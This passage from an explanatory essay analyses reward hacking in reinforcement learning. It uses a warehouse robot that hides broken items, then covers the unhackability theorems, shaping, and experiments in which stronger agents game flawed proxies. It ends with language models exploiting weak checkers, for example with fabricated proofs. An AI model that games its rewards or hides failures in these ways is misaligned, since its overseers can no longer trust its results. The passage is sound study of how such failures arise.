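| shortcut | −5 | −10 |
| careful 70% of the time, shortcut 30% | 0.6 | −1.6 |

The robot and the designer rank the three pure actions in the same order. But if the robot can also choose at random, it prefers the 70/30 mixture to standing idle, while the designer prefers that it stand idle, so the robot's payoff and the designer's value form a hackable pair.

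This happens at every penalty except 20. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities, then any two nontrivial rewards that form an unhackable pair must be equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies. This is roughly because a policy's total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions slope in different directions, some small step always raises one and lowers the other.

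For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues found that every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses some of its rankings. Just before a ranking reverses, there has to be a tie, and the reward at that tie is the proxy. The same happens in the warehouse. As p falls from 20, the order of the three pure actions stays the same until p = 10, where the shortcut and idling both score 0. At that point the proxy ranks the two equally although the designer does not, but it doesn't reverse any of her rankings.

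*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the finite result by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action) don't all lie on one line. This rules out sets of just two policies. If the robot could only choose between the careful route and the shortcut, a proxy would rank them correctly, reverse their order or score them equally, and scoring them equally would be trivial. The correction doesn't change the main conclusions.

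### What follows when the set of policies grows

Adding a policy can create a disagreement between the two rewards but can't remove one. An unhackable pair of rewards may therefore become hackable as the agent's options grow, but not the reverse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, the reward is unhackable, because the one unrewarded room is never worth more than a rewarded one. Now suppose the robot can also clean a garage worth 1, and the reward doesn't change. Cleaning the kitchen and garage is worth 2 to the owner but earns the robot nothing, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and earns it 1. Adding the garage makes the same reward hackable, because the robot can now earn more by doing work that is worth less to the owner.

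The finite theorem still guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists for the larger set, but it may be a different proxy, and the designer may be unable to implement it. In the warehouse with hiding at h = 4.5, a reward that penalized the robot for each hidden item would work, but the designer can set only the penalty on recorded breakages.

A pair can also be hackable without anything going wrong. At p = 5.1 the shortcut gives the robot a much higher payoff than idling but is worth much less to the designer, so the pair is hackable. Yet the robot's best response is the careful route, which gives the designer 1.745. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a disagreement even if the agent would never come across it, such as one over a dishwashing robot that solves climate change and neglects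 the dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive", since it rejects nearly every proxy anyone would use.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same result holds even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. At p = 15, a robot that idles 10% of the time and is otherwise careful scores 2.70 on the proxy, and one that takes the shortcut 3% of the time and is otherwise careful scores 2.76. The designer values the first at 1.80 and the second at 1.64, so she prefers the first. She loses only 0.16 if the proxy picks the second, but the theorem doesn't distinguish this from a loss of 12.

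The theorem shows that a new action may create a disagreement, but not whether the agent will act on it or how much harm would result. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the possible policies or the optimization. The success of the first option, like that of Arbital's list of approved strategies, depends on what is restricted. A list of three routes doesn't prevent hiding if the robot can still move its gripper freely along each route. A list that fixed every movement would prevent it, but would also rule out better ways of carrying the goods.

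### Which new actions are harmless?

A new action does no harm if the robot doesn't choose it. Suppose the robot finds a slow route with a task value of 5 and only 0.1 breakages. At p = 5, this route gives the robot 4.5, which is less than the careful route gives, so it stays on the careful route. The designer is no worse off, although she would have preferred the slow route, which would give her 2.75. At p = 20, the slow route gives the robot 3 and the careful route gives it 2, so it switches, and the designer's result rises from 1 to 2.

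When the robot does switch, and the sensors record all the damage, she can work out the most she could lose. Let D be the number of items the new action breaks. The robot takes it only if R(b) − pD is at least 6 − 0.2p. Putting that into her own value, R(b) − 20D, shows that her loss compared with the careful route is at most

(20 − p) × (D − 0.2)

At p = 5, a new action that breaks no more than the careful route can't hurt her, but with one that breaks more, she can lose up to 15 for each extra item. At p = 20, no new action can hurt her. Above 20, the new actions that can hurt her are overcautious ones that break less than the careful route. At p = 25, the most she can lose this way is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so with accurate sensors, a penalty slightly too high is much safer against unknown actions than one far too low. Linear contracts are based on the same idea.

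The limit disappears if the robot can hide damage. Hiding is then harmless only if it lowers the robot's payoff by more than 4 + 0.2p, where p is the penalty. That threshold is 5 at the computed optimum, p = 5, and 8 at p = 20, the penalty that would otherwise have been safest.

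## What happens when the agent plans further ahead, or less far, than assumed?

The warehouse designer can list every action and still choose the wrong penalty if she misjudges how far ahead the robot looks. So far, the robot has lost the penalty on the same day as it broke the item. Suppose instead that the sensors record a breakage at once, but the robot's score falls only at a stocktake 10 days later. If the robot has a discount factor of γ per day, it counts a loss 10 days away at γ^10 of its full size. The careful route is then at least as good for it as the shortcut when

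p ≥ 5 / γ^10

A robot with γ = 0.99 needs a penalty p of about 5.5, and one with γ = 0.9 needs about 14.3. The table shows what happens if the designer sets p slightly above each figure.

| Penalty p | Robot's discount factor | Penalty as the robot counts it | Robot's payoff: careful | Robot's payoff: shortcut | Robot's choice | Designer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.99 | 5.06 | 4.99 | 4.94 | careful | 1.72 |
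| 5.6 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 5.61 | 8.05 | shortcut | −10.28 |
| 14.4 | 0.99 | 13.02 | 3.40 | −3.02 | careful | 1.28 |
| 14.4 | 0.9 | 5.02 | 5.00 | 4.98 | careful | 1.28 |

She gives up 0.44 if she mistakes a patient robot for an impatient one, whereas the opposite mistake leaves her 12 below what she expected. Assuming impatience therefore seems safer, and accurate sensors make it easy to do. After the robot discounts it, the penalty only has to lie between 5 and 30, as before, so a penalty of 29 works for every discount factor from 0.84 to 1 and leaves her with 0.55.

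Most of that room disappears if the robot can hide a broken item by giving up 5.5 in reward, because the counted penalty must stay between 5 and 7.5. A single value of p then works only for discount factors within about 4% of each other. Suppose the designer sets p = 14.4 for a robot with γ = 0.9, and an upgrade raises γ to 0.99. The robot now counts the penalty as 13 instead of 5, so the careful route gives it 3.40 while hiding still gives it 4.5. It starts hiding broken items, and the designer's result falls to −10.72.

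Some agents look a fixed number of steps ahead instead of discounting. A robot that looks less than 10 days ahead ignores the stocktake, so no penalty will deter it unless the designer applies the penalty sooner after the breakage.

### A preparation that pays off only later

When penalties are again immediate, with p = 5, and hiding takes 5.5 off the robot's reward, the careful route gives the robot 5 a day and hiding gives it 4.5. Suppose the robot can also give up 12 once to widen the gap under the shelves, after which hiding takes off only 1 and gives it 9 a day. Over n days, the robot gets 5n by staying careful and 9n − 12 by widening the gap and then hiding, so widening the gap is better only if n is greater than 3. Over 30 days, it gets 258 by widening the gap and 150 by staying careful.

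A robot that looks three or fewer days ahead leaves the gap alone, however often it replans. One that looks four days ahead widens it, and the designer's daily result drops from 1.75 to −10.25. The second robot has no extra actions available, so the designer could test the first robot for any length of time without learning that the second would widen the gap.

Raising p makes the preparation more attractive because it lowers the payoff of the careful route but doesn't change the payoff of hiding. The agent breaks even on the gap after 12 / (3 + 0.2p) days, which is 3 days at p = 5 and about 2.7 at p = 7.5.

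If the designer can detect a widened gap, she could fine the robot for it. With a discount factor γ and no limit on how far ahead it plans, the robot gains 4 / (1 − γ) − 12 from the preparation. A one-off fine would have to exceed 28 at γ = 0.9 and 388 at γ = 0.99. A charge of more than 4 for every day the gap stays open works at any horizon, because it cancels the daily gain. Repairing the gap every three days also works, because the robot never recovers the 12 it lost by preparing.

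Patience helped the designer when the penalty came late, and here it hurts her, because the late consequence is a gain for the robot.

### What can a leader gain from a short-sighted follower?

A designer who believes that her robot looks only three days ahead may decide to leave the gap open. Suppose that blocking it permanently would lower her payoff by 0.5 a day. With the gap blocked, she gets 1.25 a day from any robot. With the gap open, she gets 1.75 a day from a short-sighted robot and −10.25 from a far-sighted one. Leaving it open gives her a higher expected payoff only if the chance of a far-sighted robot is below 0.5/12, or about 4%.

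In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) study the same kind of assumption about how far an agent plans ahead, in games with hidden information such as poker. After the leader commits to a strategy, the follower looks k moves ahead, scores each position it can reach at that depth, and picks the action with the highest expected score. It may later abandon its plan, because after a few moves it can see deeper into the game.

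The leader's best commitment is easy to compute only if the follower looks one move ahead, always knows exactly where it is in the game, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or against the leader. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Breaking ties in the leader's favor makes the computation harder because she has to search for the best combination of her own moves and the follower's tie-breaking choices. When the follower breaks ties against her, she faces an ordinary zero-sum game, for which fast methods exist.

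In the experiments, the follower scored positions by what they would be worth under equilibrium play, sometimes with random errors added. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, a leader who moved first could profit from a follower that looked one move ahead, even when the follower's scores were exact. A follower that looked two moves ahead got the full value of the game, which eliminated the leader's extra profit. At both depths, the leader's winnings rose steadily as the scores became noisier. In a larger game with two kings and two jacks, the follower that looked one move ahead did much worse than the one that looked two moves ahead when the noise was low, but about equally badly when it was high.

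Kroer and Sandholm computed a new strategy for each lookahead depth. Their results therefore show how the leader's gain shrinks as the follower looks deeper, but not how much she loses by using a strategy made for a depth of one against a follower with a depth of two. The method also requires the leader to know the follower's scores, and they warn that a leader who is wrong about them can be exploited. They consider this unlikely when the follower is a fare dodger or a biological process that adapts step by step, because neither would design a strategy around her mistakes. The warehouse robot, however, can exploit the designer's mistake without knowing about it, just by looking one day further ahead.

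### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Limited foresight also harms the designer when it stops the agent from doing what she wants. She may then do better by giving the agent a reward that differs from her own goal. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, formalizes this choice, crediting the original version to earlier work by Singh and colleagues. The designer has a fixed objective and a set of rewards she could give the agent. For each reward R in the set, the agent produces a history h of states and actions in its environment. She looks for the R that makes

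E[U(h)], with h produced by the agent when it pursues R

as large as possible, where U(h) is what the history is worth to her. This has the same two-level form as the penalty problem, but the inner level is whatever the actual agent does, with its limits, instead of a best response. If the set includes her own objective, the best reward in it can't do worse than that objective.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on five kinds of limited agent. In the first test, a simulated bird searched for worms in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and after the bird ate it, a new one appeared in one of the other two. The designer's objective gave 1 point for each worm eaten. The bird planned d steps ahead, and from the worst position it needed eight steps to reach a worm. When d was less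 than eight, the bird sometimes found no reward within its planning range and moved at random.

The alternative rewards added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't recently taken in its current location, which led it to search the corridors systematically. The experiment compared the best mix found of worm reward and bonus with the worm reward alone at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird didn't plan, so the reward made no difference. At depth 8 or more it found every worm by planning, so no reward could improve on the worm reward alone. At depths in between, the mixed reward helped greatly, in some cases improving performance by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

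Three further tests used birds with unlimited planning depth but poor information or poor models of their surroundings:

| Agent's limit | Worms per step, designer's own reward | Worms per step, best special reward | Worms per step, reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees a worm only when standing on it | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| cannot tell two dark cells apart | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
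| ignores how a fan's wind depends on the worm's position | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the first row, the reference agent remembers which places it has checked. In the other two rows, it takes a longer route around the trouble spot. With the designer's reward, the bird in the first row scored lower than the 0.0060 of a bird moving at random. In the dark grid and the windy grid, the best reward included a large penalty for entering places where the bird's predictions had been wrong, so the bird avoided them. A reward tuned for the dark grid also worked well in the windy one, and vice versa.

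The fifth agent learned to swing up a two-jointed arm, using a coarse approximation of how good each position was. The best reward found was based on the height of the tip and was roughly the same at every level of coarseness. It helped at all but the coarsest level, where the approximation was too crude for the agent to use the reward.

### How does the best reward change when the limit changes?

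In one example from Sorg's thesis, the best reward reverses as the agent's lifetime changes. The agent lives in a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it carries a worm to the fish without eating it. The agent learns by trial and error and needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg varied its lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length. The agent is limited here by the time it has to learn, not by how far ahead it plans.

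For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit. The best reward made worms very attractive and heavily penalized eating fish, even though the designer valued fish 25 times as much as worms. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward instead favored eating fish and penalized eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't stop for worms on the way to the fish. Agents that explored more by acting at random found fishing harder to learn, and their switch came at longer lifetimes.

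An agent whose reward was chosen for a lifetime of 25,000 steps settles at the worms. If its designer then lets it run for 50,000 steps, the penalty on fish keeps it from the food she values most. Doubling the lifetime makes the right penalty harmful, even though the agent, its actions and the grid stay the same.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that special rewards stop helping once an agent has no limits, since such an agent serves the designer best by pursuing the designer's own objective. The depth experiment fits this, as no reward beat the plain one at depth 8. But the conjecture concerns the reward the designer would choose for the unlimited agent. If she keeps a reward tuned for a weaker agent, a better planner pursues it more effectively, including the bonuses and penalties that made sense only for the weaker agent. The depth experiment didn't measure this, because Sorg and colleagues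 tuned a new reward for each depth.

A designer can also look for one reward that produces the same behaviour across a range of discount factors. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, define a reward's subjective discount as the lowest discount factor from which the desired behaviour stays optimal up to the environment's own discount factor. They generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, and about 5,000 of them made the desired behaviour optimal. The best of those had subjective discounts of around 0.55. A linear program that required the desired action to beat every other by a minimum margin at both ends of the range found a reward with a subjective discount of nearly zero. That reward was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava.

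They wanted faster learning, and this reward gave the agent 88,364 correct preferences in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the usual reward. A wide range of discount factors also protects a designer who is unsure how short-sighted her agent is, unless the agent is more patient than the top of the range. Widening the range can shrink the margin to zero, which would bring back the fragile ties of the computed optimum, so they also had to set a minimum margin.

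### Potential-based shaping

Some rewards help a limited agent and are safe to leave in place when the limit goes away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe them. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the agent's reward whenever it moves from s to s′. If the agent starts in s₀ and the task never ends, the discounted sum of these additions is

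(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)) + …

If the potential is bounded, every term except −φ(s₀) cancels. The additions change the total by the same amount whatever the agent does, so they don't change which behaviour is best. In a task that ends, the same holds if the final state has potential zero.

Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving in the right direction. At first they didn't penalize moving in the wrong direction, and the bicycle went round in circles. A reward based on a potential that rises towards the goal would have subtracted on each retreat roughly what it added on each approach. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes a converse result that any other kind of added reward may make the agent's best behaviour worse for the designer unless she knows more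 about the environment.

Shaping solves the stocktake problem. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 counts only today's reward, and p = 5.6. The designer sets the potential to zero when no penalty is pending and to −0.99^d × 5.6 when one is due in d days. Breaking an item now immediately reduces the robot's reward by 0.99^10 × 5.6 = 5.06. The shaping reward is then zero until the stocktake, when it is 5.6 and cancels the real penalty. The short-sighted robot stays on the careful route, where it gets 4.99 instead of 4.94. A robot that looks all the way to the stocktake was already counting a loss of 5.06, so shaping makes no difference to it.

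The guarantee holds only if the formula uses the agent's own discount factor. If the robot's discount factor is actually 0.9, the same additions change its best choice from the shortcut to the careful route, which happens to be what the designer wants. The software must also be able to detect from the current state that a penalty is coming. If nobody knows of the breakage until the stocktake, the designer has to base the potential on something else, such as which route the robot took.

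In practice, shaping can preserve the right behaviour without helping the agent find it. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) trained an agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which it can do only by first rolling up the opposite slope. When they rewarded the car's distance from the bottom directly, the agent got further early in training but later learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. When they used the same distance as a potential, the agent didn't exploit it but didn't learn any faster. They suggest that each time the car rolled back down, it lost the bonus it had gained by climbing.

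They then let the potential depend on the agent's whole training history instead of only its current state. When the potential was based on a smoothed record of the furthest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't exploit the bonus. They prove that such potentials leave the agent's best behaviour almost unchanged in the long run, provided the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Under those conditions the potential eventually almost stops rising, and it then barely favours one behaviour over another.

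These methods have done less well on harder tasks. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, to test three earlier methods that preserve the best behaviour. None of them beat an ordinary bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The team's own method did better than the ordinary bonus. It corrects the bonus only when the agent's estimates show that the bonus would change which action is best. It is not potential-based, and it relies on what the agent has learned about the particular environment.

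Sorg found that even the best potential-based reward is not always the best reward for a limited agent. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives one reason why potential-based shaping has a modest influence. For many learners, it has exactly the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is, and experience gradually overwrites those estimates.

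### Why shaping cannot forbid anything

Shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it also leaves bad behaviour in place if the original reward makes that behaviour best. Suppose a robot has γ = 0.9 and the designer gives every state with a widened gap a potential of −100. Widening the gap now lowers the robot's reward by an extra 90 at once. But on every later day the shaping reward adds 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10, and the discounted value of these additions is exactly 90, which cancels the penalty.

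A robot that can't see far enough ahead to count the refunds won't widen the gap. Without shaping, the robot widens the gap if it looks at least 4 days ahead. With a potential of −100 it must look 16 days ahead, and with a potential of −1,000 it must look 35 days ahead, so making the potential ten times larger only about doubles the foresight needed. A robot with unlimited foresight still gains 28 from widening the gap. A daily penalty of more than 4 would stop that robot too by changing what is best for it, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

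## What happened in experiments when the learner was changed or made stronger?

A direct test of the warehouse design would keep the penalty at 5, swap in a more capable robot and record the designer's result. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran tests of this kind in simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). For each task, they wrote down a true reward, trained increasingly capable agents on the same flawed version of it (the proxy), and scored the agents on both.

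Some of Pan and colleagues' agents controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, and others tightened or loosened social distancing rules day by day in a simulated city modelled on Austin, Texas. They also used the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. They measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its neural network, and raised the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

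| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalizes acceleration too little | no | – |
| Traffic | penalizes lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | rewards average speed instead of short commutes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | counts health costs too little | no | – |
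| COVID | leaves out political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | counts smooth movement too little | no | – |
| Riverraid | rewards survival and penalizes shooting, instead of rewarding points | no | – |
| Diabetes | measures health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

### A car that never merges

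In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 25 metres per second if a ramp car merges and at 27 if it doesn't. If it merges, the average over all 21 cars is 25. If it stays stopped, the average is 20 × 27 / 21 = 25.7. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, although the ramp car never completes its commute.

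Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. It resembles the jump in the warehouse designer's result, but the warehouse robot's own payoff barely changes when it switches, whereas the proxy reward in these experiments rose sharply. This suggests that the smaller networks had been missing a behaviour with a much higher proxy reward, and weren't near a tie. A designer who only watched small networks handle the merge would have concluded that the reward worked, but one who solved for the agent's best response might have predicted the stopped car from the start.

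Two of the five declines depend on what counts as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse because the true reward also counted the political cost of restricting people before there were clear signs of infection. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's health risk, which a doctor might well prefer. They scored worse because Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the expected financial cost, as a patient with little money might. Their prices were $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so an extra unit saves money only if it cuts the chance of a visit by more than about 1 in 4,200.

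With one of the Riverraid proxies, stronger agents did better on the true reward. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, and so earned a high proxy reward.

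### Were badly weighted penalties worse than other flaws?

Only five of the nine proxies are relevant to penalties. They include a cost or penalty that the agent counts, but with the wrong weight or alongside the wrong goal. These five involve acceleration, lane changes, health costs, smooth movement and shooting. The true reward fell as networks grew in only one of them, but it fell in all four of the other cases, where the proxy measures the wrong quantity, measures it in only one place or leaves out a cost.

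Hiding broken items in the warehouse also exploits a flaw of the second kind, and it becomes worthwhile only once the robot is skilled enough to do it with little effort. But nine hand-made proxies are a small sample, and the line between the groups isn't sharp, since leaving a term out of a proxy is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A "no" in the table means only that making the learner stronger did no harm. For example, a penalty of 4 in the warehouse fails for every robot that compares payoffs accurately, so making such a robot stronger would not make the result worse.

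### More training, finer control and better information

Network size is a rough measure of ability, so Pan and colleagues tried three others, each in one environment.

When Riverraid agents trained for longer on a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward at first rose with the proxy and then fell. The table shows no harm from a larger network for this kind of flaw, so whether a proxy still works for a stronger agent can depend on how the agent was made stronger.

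In a traffic simulation, researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, then made the step smaller. Halving the step keeps every old action and adds new ones between them. As the step shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward decreased.

When a larger share of people in the COVID simulation were tested at random, the agent saw the epidemic more clearly. Its proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

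These checks show that the effect isn't limited to changes in network size, but each was run in only one environment, so they can't establish how common it is. In the agent model, finer control changes the action set, while bigger networks and longer training mostly change how well the agent chooses. None of the four measures changed how far ahead the agent was asked to plan.

### Could the designer have seen the drop coming?

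A proxy that correlates well with the true reward can still fail when the agent gets stronger. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent they checked. In most cases it was clearly positive, including in cases where the true reward later fell. It was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, but still high. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed at the merge had a negative correlation. Because the correlation is measured on the behaviour an agent already shows, it can't rule out that a stronger agent will find a different behaviour.

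Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could flag a bad agent without seeing the true reward. The program compares each new agent with a small or medium-sized one that people have already approved. At regular intervals, it measures how differently the two would act in the same situation, and it flags the new agent if the difference is large. The researchers scored three versions of the program by how often each gave a bad agent a higher alarm score than a good one, a measure on which random guessing would score 50%.

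| Task and flaw | Average difference, Jensen-Shannon | Average difference, Hellinger | Range of differences, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

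Every version scored below 60% on at least one task, so a designer must know in advance which version suits her problem. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because one of the researchers used each agent's true reward to label it good or bad and left out the ambiguous ones. An unusual agent may be better or worse than the others, and a method that measures only difference can't distinguish the two cases.

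### Rewards fitted to one learner

Pan and colleagues made their proxies flawed on purpose and did not tune them to the small networks, but designers in practice do tune their rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, which means training an agent, looking at the result, adjusting the reward and training again. If the learner stays the same throughout, the final reward may suit only that learner.

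Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer scores each 200-step episode by the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers listed 5,196 such rewards, leaving out those that obviously favoured standing at the water and drinking forever.

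Researchers ranked the rewards by how many training steps the agents spent fed, then changed one setting of the learner and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing it to 0.5 gave 0.04. Lowering the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11; this rate sets how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates. At 0.07, two rewards picked at random keep their order about 54% of the time, ignoring ties.

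One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repetitions, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed on about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99, which give more weight to future rewards, were fed on about 13,000, so a designer who chose this reward for the first group would have had poor results with the second.

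The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues trained four common learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and A2C. With one reward, DDQN averaged 232,055 fed steps and A2C only 107. The researchers chose this reward because the gap was extreme. Over 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

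All these scores add up performance throughout training, so they partly measure how fast a learner improves. The rankings might agree better if every agent trained for much longer. The experiments also used only one kind of task. Still, they suggest that how quickly an agent learns from a reward may depend on the learner. This limits what can be concluded from the search by Sowerby, Zhou and Littman for rewards that speed up learning, which relied mostly on one algorithm with fixed settings.

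None of these changes clearly makes the learner stronger or weaker. Booth and colleagues tuned rewards to one learner and tested them on a different one. Pan and colleagues made the learner stronger without first tuning the rewards to a learner. Neither study tuned a penalty to a weak learner and then tested it on a stronger one, which is the case that should worry the warehouse designer most.

### What experts did in an hour

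Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for the same task. Each had an hour and could also choose the algorithm and its settings. On average, they tried about four rewards each. Almost all of them added rewards or penalties beyond the plain count of fed steps, though every algorithm on offer could learn from that count alone.

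The researchers checked whether each participant's final reward made the intended behaviour optimal. It did for 25 of the 30 participants when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant set the reward at −1 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 1 when it was neither. The best behaviour under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, because an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at almost every step, while one that goes for food will often get thirsty there and have to walk back at −1 a step.

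Most participants had chosen reward values by judging how good each state was in itself, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant noticed that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too harsh, because the agent would incur it on every trip back to the water. This is some evidence about penalties in particular, since the agent learned to stay near the water under a penalty that was meant to keep it both fed and watered.

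To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. They retrained agents on each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a reward the participant had tried and abandoned beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 fed steps with at least one algorithm. This is a fairly loose test, because a reward can fail it by doing badly on an algorithm the participant never meant to use. But a designer's reward faces the same test when a successor keeps it and replaces the learner.

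### When language models write the rewards

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. The model writes a reward as a short program, a learner trains on it, and the model revises the program based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that compares such methods under matched training budgets on simulated robot tasks. BIRD uses the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks, so it varies the reward but not the learner's strength.

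In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. The benchmark's reference reward for walking favours an upright posture, a forward speed near one metre per second and little effort. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

The only two raters had both helped write the paper. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the study's purpose. They also agreed less about whether a movement was natural (a rank correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). More convincing evidence, which doesn't depend on the raters, comes from two simple control programs the researchers wrote. These hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and they earned a comparable reference reward. The reward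 itself therefore gives high scores to strange movement, whichever learner finds it.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate reward that represents the patient's preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Further rounds of revision didn't bring the written rewards closer to the reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between the two on ten robot-arm tasks, where 0 means they favour the same behaviour. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. Closeness to the reference reward also hardly predicted which policies did well on the benchmark. The search finds rewards that train this learner well, which the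 experts in the hungry-and-thirsty task were trying to do by hand.

A stronger learner can also help. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers deliberately chose a modest learner, because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. The details of the reward matter less when a task has a clear end state that a capable agent will reach anyway. They matter more for walking, where people also care how the robot moves.

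The designer's skill also affects the result. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write rewards for one learning algorithm, PPO. A common failure was what they call reward flooding, in which added rewards pile up whether or not the agent finishes the task. In a grid where the agent has to find a key and open a door, they trained PPO on several written rewards with several random seeds each, and attributed 96% of the variation in success to which reward was used, with a wide interval of 66% to 100%. In a task where the agent has to get past lava, average success was 64% with no added reward and 38% with a reward written in one attempt. They also tested whether feedback from a short training run improved the rewards, using three language models as designers on two tasks. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction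 for multiple tests.

### Language models as the agents

Language models are also trained on rewards, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that more capable models exploit flawed rewards more. In its account, a reward compresses many human concerns into one score, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a flawed checker may be unable to tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. Training then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring answer is easiest to produce, and the model and its evaluator may develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

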